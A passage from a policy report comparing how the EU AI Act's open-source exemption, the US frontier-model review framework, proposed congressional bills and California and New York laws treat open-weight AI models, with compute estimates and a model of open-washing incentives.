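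Regulators lose more information under the exemption, because exempt developers don't have to keep technical documentation. This documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, the data, the computing power and the energy used. Other developers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on request. Nobody can reconstruct most of it from the weights. The AI Office can still ask an exempt developer questions, but the developer may never have recorded the answers. An exempt developer does at least need to know how much computing power it used, because a large enough total would end the exemption.

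### The summary of training content

Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. EU law lets copyright holders opt out of having their work mined for data, and the policy must cover how the provider finds and respects those opt-outs.

The Commission published a template for the training-data summary on 24 July 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Developers state what types of data they used and roughly how much, name the large public datasets, and say whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data. They also list the domains from which they scraped the most content, generally the top 10%. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

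A national newspaper can probably learn from such a summary that its site was a major source, but the author of a small blog probably can't tell whether the blog was used. An auditor can't search the summary for a particular document, as researchers did with LAION's list of image addresses. The summary is also much less detailed than the data information the OSI requires.

Many developers hadn't published even this much when enforcement began in August 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The lab, a research group in Dublin, thinks the AI Office should take particular interest in the missing Chinese summaries because Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reportedly performs about as well as the larger American models.

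The summary is a separate duty, not a condition of the exemption. A developer that publishes its weights under the MIT licence but never writes the summary would be breaking the law, yet would still be exempt from the other three duties.

### Which licences qualify

Lawmakers didn't explain in detail what makes a licence "free and open-source", but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

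A licence must grant all four rights of access, use, modification and distribution. Access means that anyone interested can get the model without paying. A developer may verify users for security reasons, but not in a way that unfairly discriminates, for example by country of origin. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- a limit to non-commercial or research use
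- a ban on passing the model on
- a requirement to get another licence above a certain number of users
- a requirement to get a separate commercial licence for specific uses

Developers may require credit, and they may require people who redistribute the model to keep the same or comparable terms.

The guidelines are less clear about banned uses. The European Commission first says that a licence should allow use without any restrictions apart from those two. A few paragraphs later, it accepts "specific, safety-oriented terms" that bar uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular groups of users. The second passage only makes sense as an exception to the first, although the Commission doesn't present it that way.

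BLOOM's licence shows how hard the exception is to apply. Its ban on using the model to help police predict who will commit a crime protects fundamental rights and could well qualify. Its ban on publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it seems less proportionate, because it covers harmless product descriptions as well as propaganda. A developer can't be sure in advance whether such bans will qualify. The OSI would reject both, so the Commission's test is looser on this point.

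Moonshot's Kimi K2 probably qualifies for the exemption, but its Kimi K3 probably does not. K2's licence requires very large products to display the model's name, which looks like an ordinary credit requirement even though it applies only above a certain size. K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement before they use the model commercially. That term is very close to the Commission's examples of disqualifying restrictions and should rule K3 out.

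### What counts as making money

Under Recital 103, the exemption does not cover AI components that a developer sells or that are "otherwise monetised", including through technical support or software platforms. Read literally, this could exclude almost every company that publishes weights, since most also sell something connected with the model.

The European Commission reads the recital more generously. It counts a model as monetised if the developer:

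- lets academics use it free but charges businesses, or charges above a certain scale
- charges for support without which the model wouldn't work, or makes users buy support or training to get access
- hosts the model only on its own site and charges for access or shows paid advertisements there
- requires personal data in return, unless it uses the data strictly for the model's security

A company that gives away a model's weights can sell optional support, extra tools or a premium version with more features and still qualify for the exemption, so long as the free model remains fully usable. The Commission also ignores payments between microenterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover or assets.

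Some developers, including DeepSeek and Mistral, publish a model's weights and also sell access through an API. The Commission objects to paid hosting when it is the only way to get the model, so selling API access alongside a free download should not disqualify the model from the exemption. This is an inference from the Commission's examples, and a court that read the recital more literally could disagree.

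### What the developer can keep secret

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, the architecture and the usage information clearly enough for people to run, change and redistribute the model. The training data and training code can stay private, so models that are only open-weight can qualify. This is the biggest difference between the Act's idea of open source and the OSI's.

| | AI Act exemption, as the Commission reads it | Open Source AI Definition |
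|---|---|---|
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Training code | Not required | Required |
| Training data | Not required | Not required, but the developer must describe it in detail |
| Banned uses | Some safety-related bans allowed | None allowed |
| Selling the model | Ends the exemption | Allowed |
| Very capable models | Excluded | Included |

The EU exemption and the definition of Open Source AI overlap, but each covers models the other excludes. A model released under an MIT licence with no information about how it was made can get the exemption, but it isn't Open Source AI. A model released with full code and data information is Open Source AI whatever its size, but above a certain size the EU will regulate it much like a closed model.

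The two remaining duties, the summary and the copyright policy, help copyright holders more than safety researchers, because the summary is a poor substitute for the technical documentation on questions such as what the developer filtered out or what its own tests found.

### How a model crosses the 10^25 line

A model has systemic risk, in the Act's sense, if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to define in law, so Article 51 uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model is in this class if its developer used more than 10^25 operations, or individual steps of arithmetic, to train it. For most language models, a good approximation is

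C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, nearly four times the threshold. Meta couldn't have claimed the exemption even if it had released the model under the MIT licence.

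The European Commission counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward a model's training compute, along with the main training run. Synthetic data counts even if the developer discarded it, but not if it is publicly accessible. Failed experiments, safety tests, and the training of any larger model whose outputs the new model was trained on don't count. A company could therefore train a huge model, keep it private, and publish a smaller one distilled from it that stays below the compute threshold. The developer's estimate of training compute only has to be accurate to within 30%.

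A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Companies plan their computing power in advance, so they will often know this before training starts. The developer can use test scores or forecasts of them to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and the extra duties apply in the meantime. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none.

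The Commission acknowledges that which models count as "most advanced" changes over time. A model just over the threshold in late 2026 may be far behind the leading ones, so its developer could reasonably argue that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An efficient open-weight model could lose the exemption this way, and its developer would have to wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

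The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, because lawmakers didn't consider transparency and an open licence sufficient reason to excuse their developers from the Act's obligations. This fits the argument that nobody can recall published weights, but the duty to keep reducing risks for as long as people use a model is hard to apply to open models.

Someone who fine-tunes a published model rarely takes on a provider's duties. The Commission treats that person as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning changes the original significantly, which it takes to mean using more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the documentation, copyright and summary duties cover only the modification. If the original had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the new model has it too.

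### Four models put through the test

The Commission hasn't announced a decision on any of the following models, so each conclusion about them is an inference from its rules. The inference about Llama 4's licence is the strongest, because the Commission uses almost the same clause as an example.

| Step | Llama 4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral Large 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the licence qualify? | No | Yes (MIT) | Yes (Apache 2.0) | Yes (Apache 2.0) |
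| Is the model free of charge? | For most users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the required parts public? | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Is it below 10^25 operations? | Makes no difference | Yes, by estimate | Unknown | Yes, by estimate |
| Likely result | Not exempt | Exempt | Exempt if below the threshold | Exempt |

Llama 4 does not meet the first requirement because of Meta's 700-million-user clause. Meta also refuses to license the models to people and companies based in the EU, which would probably disqualify them on its own, since the Commission requires access for anyone interested.

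That refusal raises the question of whether Meta is the provider in the EU. Under the guidelines, a developer can avoid the role by excluding the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the duties then fall on whoever brings a product containing the model into the EU. Meta would probably still be the provider, because its exclusion is only partial and lets an American company build a product on Llama 4 and sell it to Europeans. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so Meta would have some time.

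Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 free, under a licence with almost no conditions. DeepSeek also sells access, but buying it is optional. The company built R1 on its V3 base model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. To reach the threshold, R1's later training would have had to use twice as much computing power as V3's training, which is very unlikely. R1 should therefore be exempt unless the Commission designates it, even though outsiders know little about its data.

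DeepSeek would still have to provide the summary and the copyright policy, but possibly not until 2027. The European Commission treats everything a developer makes from one large training run as the same model, whatever its name, and acknowledges that a new release can therefore still benefit from the 2027 deadline. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V3.1, built on the same base, in August 2025, so V3.1 would seem to get the same two extra years as V3.

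Mistral Large 3 is the closest case. Its Apache 2.0 licence fully meets the Commission's licensing requirements, and Mistral's paid services are optional. The company has said nothing about its training data, but that doesn't affect the exemption. Whether the model qualifies therefore depends on how much computing power was used to train it. The model has 675 billion parameters and uses about 41 billion of them for each token, so it would have reached the threshold at roughly 41 trillion training tokens. That is a lot of text, but a large company could have used that much in 2025, and fine-tuning and private synthetic data would lower the number needed. Mistral hasn't published its training details, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

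If Mistral Large 3 is below the systemic-risk threshold, the exemption frees Mistral from preparing two sets of documents. Mistral is French, so it never needed an EU representative. If the model is above the threshold, Mistral must meet every obligation on the list, including the evaluations and incident reports, despite the model's permissive licence. The model came out in December 2025, so the 2027 deadline doesn't apply unless it shares a training run with an older model.

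Olmo 3 passes every step by a wide margin. Its 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens give about 1.1 × 10^24 operations for the main phase of training. The hardware provides a second check. A chip of the type Ai2 used can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,024 of them running at full speed for 56 days would do about 5 × 10^24, half the threshold of 10^25.

Ai2 may not need the exemption. The Act covers models that a developer supplies as part of a commercial activity, but not those that exist solely for scientific research. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, lists research models among those that can avoid some or all of the duties. Ai2 is a non-profit, but it lets companies use Olmo in their products, so it could be difficult to prove that Olmo exists solely for research. If the Act does apply,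 Ai2 must provide a summary of Olmo's training data, even though anyone can already download the full data.

Developers of fully open models can't count on staying below the threshold. The Swiss model Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. A successor twice as large, trained on the same amount of text, would cross the threshold. Its developers would lose the exemption even if they published every document and line of code, unless they persuaded the Commission that the model was far behind the most advanced ones.

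### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish violations until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to fix problems, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to recall a model. For an open-weight model, a recall would stop new official downloads but wouldn't remove existing copies.

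The Commission seems to prefer discussion to formal enforcement. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies. It expects to hold more of these after August 2026 and to use its formal powers when these aren't enough. The April 2026 version of the Commission's FAQ gives the same three conditions for the open-source exemption as the guidelines and adds no new test.

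The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly, sending out requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 developers, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office evidently expected companies to have already checked whether their models had systemic risk, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. Mätzler had found the office very cooperative before the requests.

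The Digital Omnibus on AI, which slightly amended the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, just before enforcement of the Act began. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) highlights later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibited practices, more room to process personal data when checking for bias, and a larger role for the AI Office. None of these amendments alters the conditions of the open-source exemption.

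The AI Office's larger role affects who supervises products built on open models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the Omnibus makes the AI Office the sole overseer of an AI system when the same company or group made both the system and its underlying model. The AI Office therefore oversees Mistral's own chatbot. A bank that downloads Mistral's weights and builds a loan adviser would normally answer to a national authority, which may know far less about the model.

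No decision on a claimed open-source exemption appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Commission's known enforcement work has concerned other issues. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Both companies keep their main models closed.

The largest open-weight developers may never claim the exemption, because their best models are too capable to qualify. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would publish the weights, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that a model at that level would count as a systemic risk either way. Muse Spark Open, which Meta published in October, would also be excluded by its licence, which stops large companies from deploying it without a further agreement.

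A dispute over the exemption is more likely to start with a complaint from a company that builds on a mid-sized model. Since 31 July 2026, the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has let companies that build products on someone else's model report its developer for breaking Articles 53 to 55. For example, a software firm might ask the developer of an open-weight model for the information that non-exempt providers must give it, and be told that the developer is exempt. If the firm complained, the Commission would have to decide whether the licence is free enough, whether the developer makes money from the model, and how much computing power was used to train it.

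## The US review framework and its exclusion of open models

In the EU, a model loses the open-source exemption once it is powerful enough. The US government's voluntary testing scheme covers only the most powerful models, and officials have reportedly left open ones out of it. The White House hasn't published the scheme's rules, so outsiders have only press reports, based mostly on unnamed sources, about how it treats open models.

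### The executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides where that threshold lies. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to covered models before release.

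Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. These partners would get the model before the public does, which would give them time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers could use the model against them.

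Trump's order never mentions open or closed models. It also doesn't define a covered frontier model, leaving that to the agencies, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July. Its wording would allow an open-weight model to be covered if it were good enough at hacking. The service also warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers refused to take part or if officials set narrow criteria. Officials apparently created such a gap by setting narrow criteria in the framework.

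### What journalists have reported about the framework

The agencies finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went through it with a group of companies. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) lists Meta and Nvidia, which both publish model weights, among them. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that the White House planned to share the details only with companies that take part.

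Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the framework's contents, relying on several people briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. Officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The sources also said that, under one clause, nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

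During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Several parts of the government would share the review.

Reports differ on which open models the exclusion covers. Axios describes it as covering open models in general. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) says it covers only models made by US companies. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua says the same in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026), and adds that other open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities jump.

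The difference matters less in practice than the wording suggests. Xinhua also reports that officials want only closed American models submitted, which would leave out Chinese open models at first even if the exclusion didn't mention them. Chinese laboratories were also unlikely to volunteer. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. The wording would matter more if officials later extended testing to foreign models.

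"Closed-source" is an ambiguous term. If it means any model that isn't open source by the OSI's definition, it includes Llama, Kimi and nearly every other open-weight model. The reporting suggests a narrower meaning, in which a model stops being closed when its developer publishes the weights, but nobody outside the process can confirm this definition without the text.

### How the American test differs from the EU's

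The table compares the EU's exemption for general-purpose models, as the European Commission reads it, with the American exclusion as journalists describe it.

| | EU exemption | US exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| What an open developer avoids | Two sets of documents and the appointment of an EU representative | A request to submit the model for testing before release |
| Weights | Must be public | Apparently must be public |
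| Licence | Must allow access, use, modification and distribution | No known condition |
| Charging for the model | Ends the exemption | No known effect |
| Training data and code | May stay private, apart from a summary of the data | No known condition |
| The most capable models | Never exempt | Excluded from testing if they are open |
| Text of the rule | Public | Unpublished |

The American framework has no known equivalent of the EU's conditions on licences and income, which would make its test much easier to pass. For example, the licence for Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify it in the EU even if the model were much weaker, but in the United States its published weights seem to be enough.

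The US exclusion and the EU exemption also affect different models. The American scheme was never likely to cover small models such as Olmo 3, so the exclusion makes no difference to them. It matters only for open models powerful enough to be covered if their weights were private, and the EU does not exempt such models.

The US government can still test an open model after release without asking anyone, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but it loses the time before release. Hospitals, banks and utilities among the trusted partners might get a closed model weeks before attackers do, but they would get an open-weight model on the same day as everyone else.

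### Models with open and closed versions

The reported definition is hard to apply to a model that is closed at launch and opened later, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 was. If an American company launched an equally capable model this way, a rule based on the model's status at launch would cover it, but one based on the company's plans might not. It is unclear from the published reports which rule officials chose.

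Companies don't always announce plans to publish a model's weights, and Meta didn't when it released Muse Spark 1.3. A reviewer who classified that model by what outsiders could download would have called it closed. Officials might have classified it differently if Meta had told them privately that it meant to publish the weights.

A company can also keep its strongest version closed and publish a weaker open one. On the natural reading, the framework would cover the closed version and exclude the open one, even if the company built both from the same base model. Officials would learn something about the open version from tests of the closed one, but they could miss important differences, such as the closed version's filters or data that the company removed from the open one, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

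Testing a model before publishing its weights raises a more basic problem. Every model is closed at that point because nobody outside the company has the weights, so "closed-source" can only describe what the company intends. A developer could tell officials that it plans an open release, skip the review, and then sell access through an API instead. The model would then be covered without having gone through the 30 days. Officials could require developers to come back when their plans change, but no such rule has been reported.

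The timetable in the order doesn't suit open releases either. The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, but if the developer just uploads the weights, the partners and the public get them at the same time. The developer could instead give partners hosted access first and publish the weights a few weeks later. This would give defenders their head start and leave time to act on the government's findings. The clause protecting open models, as Axios describes it, applies only after release, so it wouldn't prevent such a test.

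### Effects on competition

The exclusion spares open developers a review that could delay a release by up to a month. Nolan reports that some people expect the exclusion to help companies trying to catch up with the leaders. A month is significant because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

The advantage is larger if the review isn't really voluntary. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it isn't, pointing to the June export controls on Anthropic's models, which came ten days after Trump signed the order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, which it said the government had requested, and Axios reported in July that the administration had approved a broad launch. The think tank sees this as licensing in effect, even though the order rules out mandatory licences.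 These events came before the framework was finished, so they show how much pressure officials were willing to use, but not how the review works now.

Nolan reports that smaller and open-source laboratories nevertheless fear that, if they are left out, customers will prefer closed models that appear "government-approved". Companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model, or what submitting one would mean in practice. If the definition includes only closed-source models, a developer that asked about its open model would presumably be told it wasn't covered, however capable it was.

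The framework seems a poor way for any developer to show that its model has been approved, though. The benchmark is classified, the rules are private, and none of the reports mentions a certificate or a public list of tested models, so a bank can't look up what officials tested or whether they found a problem. CAISI's public assessment of GLM-5.2 would be far more useful to the bank. But buyers who can't examine the evidence may still be reassured that the government has looked at a model, and a company selling an untested open model would have to compete with that reassurance.

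Commentators also disagree about how the exclusion affects China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that it could help Chinese open-source companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said the administration "seems more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that Washington may want more American open models, which could compete with the Chinese ones.

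Chinese companies gain if the review slows closed American models. They would gain in the same way if officials had included open models, because they could still have refused to take part. The exclusion mainly helps American open developers such as Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the briefing. The meetings don't prove that Nvidia asked for the exclusion.

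Officials have considered other ways to deal with Chinese models. One, according to Axios, was an order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered cutting off access through its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. Hoefer describes these measures as a separate dispute over access and procurement, so a Chinese model can fall outside the testing framework and still face restrictions.

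### The plan to include powerful open models

The exclusion was under review almost as soon as companies heard about it. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), in the Daily Signal, reported on 5 August that officials had told companies at the previous day's meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a more definite plan that WIRED reported on 12 August, in which the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

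The definition of "frontier-level" would determine how much the change achieved. If it means matching the best closed models, an open model that stays six or seven months behind them on cyber capabilities, as Barry estimates, might never qualify. Yet by early 2027 that model could be as good at hacking as the closed models that worried officials in mid-2026. A fixed threshold, which Trump's order seems to envisage, would eventually cover such a model, but it would also cover more and more models each year unless the NSA kept raising it.

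There appears to be no public confirmation of the extension as of early December 2026. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest laboratories while everyone else has to work without seeing it. Stan adds that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unpublished. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

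Some critics of the secrecy accept that certain details should stay private. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. Open developers need to know how the programme works more urgently than they need details of the tests. A company about to publish weights can manage without the test questions, but it has to know whether officials expect it to contact them first.

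Another part of the White House may scrutinize open developers first. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By December the force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If it counts Meta or Amazon as a frontier developer, their open-weight models could face outside scrutiny without any change to the August framework.

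### Bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major frontier AI bills proposed by members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. It is unclear whether any of the bills defines "open" or treats open-weight models separately, but they would affect open developers in different ways.

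Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo 2026) is the least prescriptive. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. It would let the regulator block a model, but for an open-weight release this would be useful only if the regulator acted before publication. So an open developer's main concern would be how early it had to notify the regulator.

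Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If publishing weights counts as a release, an open developer would need approval before publishing them, after which a refusal would be too late. The regulator couldn't approve an open release on a trial basis, as it could with a closed model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine a model regardless of the company's plans for it, including before its weights became public. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A court would have to decide how far that liability extends for an open model. If a stranger fine-tunes a downloaded model and runs it as an agent that breaks into a company's network, the original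 developer may have had no way to know or intervene.

Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also supports a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin report. Such a switch wouldn't shut down downloaded copies of an open model. The Center for American Progress wants any government restriction on a model, explicitly including open-weight ones, to come with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

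### State laws in California and New York

Two states already have laws on frontier models, and neither exempts open ones. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, was amended to be similar to California's law.

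| Rule | Status | Definition of "open" | Treatment of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In force | None | No distinction |
| August framework | In use, unpublished | None reported | Reportedly excluded |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Unclear | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Unclear | Unclear |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Unclear | Unclear |
| SB 53 (California) | Enacted | None | Same duties as closed models |
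| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted | None | Same duties as closed models |

California lawmakers attached the duties to deploying a model, which they defined to include making it available for others to modify or copy. That covers publishing weights, so they didn't need to define "open". A large developer must publish a safety framework and, when it deploys a new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The summary could be the more demanding duty for open-weight developers such as Meta, which scored poorly on disclosing risks in the 2025 transparency index.

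SB 53 makes one allowance for open release. The developer's safety framework has to cover the protection of unreleased weights from theft, which leaves the company free to publish them later. The revenue threshold also protects small developers, regardless of openness. Ai2 would be well below it, and its Olmo 3 used about a hundredth of the computing power that would bring a model under the law. If Meta trains a model above the compute threshold, it has the same duties in California whether it publishes the weights or sells access through an API.

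## How exemptions reward calling a model open

The EU exemption and the American exclusion favour open models, while California's law does not. The exemption and the exclusion give developers a reason to make a model open, but also to make it look more open than it is.

### What counts as open-washing

Open-washing means presenting a model as more open than it is to gain reputation, users or lighter regulation. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe companies that take credit for openness without disclosing how they trained and tuned their models. It is much easier to prove that a company overstated a model's openness than to prove why it did so.

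Some developers overstate their models' openness in good faith. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes the boundary between "open source", "open-weight" and "source-available" AI as unsettled, partly because people disagree about whether ordinary open-source licences can govern weights at all. A developer that releases its weights under the MIT licence and calls the model open source may sincerely believe that weights are enough. Meta has less of an excuse for calling Llama 2 and Llama 3 open source, because their licences shut out its largest rivals. The definition of open-source software prohibited such restrictions long before anyone argued about training data.

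Others are careless. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) audited licences on Hugging Face and, according to *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code*, found that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text that the licence requires. A failure that common is unlikely to be mostly strategic.

A developer may also hold something back for legal reasons and say so, which makes the release partial but isn't open-washing. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a collection of 2,657 training articles, of which 1,226 lacked a permissive licence. The author couldn't establish whether weights trained on those articles could be released under an open licence, so the model that used them stays private. The released model's fine-tuning on this collection used only the other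 1,431. The author also discloses that the released model started from an earlier model whose training texts nobody had checked one by one.

Finally, a company may release a model's weights on genuinely open terms at a particular time because a rule rewards it for doing so. Its claim that the model is open is true, and lawmakers may have wanted this result. But the incentive becomes a problem when the reward is an exemption from a safety check.

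### The developer's sums

Roughly, a developer will claim that its model is open when

V + R > C + p × F,

where V is the value of the exemption, R is the value of the reputation and users that the label brings, C is the cost of what the developer releases, p is the chance that someone exposes a false claim, and F is the penalty. For a true claim, p is about zero. A false claim lowers C, because the developer releases less than the definition requires.

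In this invented example, a company's only reason to publish its mid-sized model is to be able to call it open. The label brings an exemption worth €6 million and a reputation worth €3 million. Publishing the weights costs €5 million in lost sales. A permissive licence raises the total cost to €7 million, because hosting companies no longer have to pay, and publishing the training data raises it to €19 million, mostly through copyright claims. The penalty for a false claim is €20 million, including the loss of the exemption. A company that falsely claims to have published its weights is always caught, because anyone can see that they are missing. It has a 90% chance of being caught if it misdescribes its licence, but a much smaller chance if it leaves out some of its training data.

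| What the law requires | Gain from a true claim | Gain from the best false claim | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 9 − 5 = 4 | 9 − 20 = −11 | Publishes the weights under a restrictive licence |
| Weights and a permissive licence | 9 − 7 = 2 | 9 − 5 − 18 = −14 | Publishes the weights under a permissive licence |
| Training data as well, with a 5% chance of detection | 9 − 19 = −10 | 9 − 7 − 1 = 1 | Publishes the weights and part of the data, and says it is all the data |
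| Training data as well, with a 25% chance of detection | 9 − 19 = −10 | 9 − 7 − 5 = −3 | Makes no claim and publishes nothing |

The permissive-licence rule works best here, since the company still releases the model and users get better terms. The data rule is the most demanding, but the company either falsely claims to comply or doesn't try to. The low detection rate is realistic, because outsiders usually can't prove that a developer trained a model only on the published data.

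A company that earns money when people run models, such as a chipmaker, might instead publish its weights under every rule and not claim the exemption under the last one. Releasing the data is also easy for a developer that planned for it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss team, was trained only on public datasets and lists the version of each one, so a definition that requires data is demanding but possible to meet. A strict licence rule might be harder for Apertus to meet, because people who download it from Hugging Face must accept a use policy.

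### When avoiding review favours a risky release

The result looks worse if the exemption is from a safety review and requires only that the company publish the weights. With the same invented figures, publishing the weights costs the company 5 and brings it 3 in reputation, so it publishes only if skipping the review is worth more than 2.

If the company believes a model is safe, it expects the review to cause only a short delay that costs 1, so it keeps the model closed and accepts the review. If it has doubts about the model, the delay costs the same, but there is also a 30% chance that officials will find a fault that costs 20 to fix. Skipping the review is then worth 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 7, so the company publishes the model. The company therefore uses the exemption for the model that most needed testing, and its calculation leaves out the harm to other people.

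A company with doubts about its model might also fear lawsuits or a scandal after release, which would raise C. The American review is voluntary, so a developer could decline it. But MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls it voluntary in name only, much as the Center for American Progress does. The example shows what the rule would reward, but there is no public evidence that any company has published a model to escape a review it expected to fail.

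### Changes of wording and licence

The EU exemption does not depend on whether a company uses the words "open source", and apparently neither does the American exclusion. Public labels, though the most visible evidence, are therefore weak evidence about exemptions.

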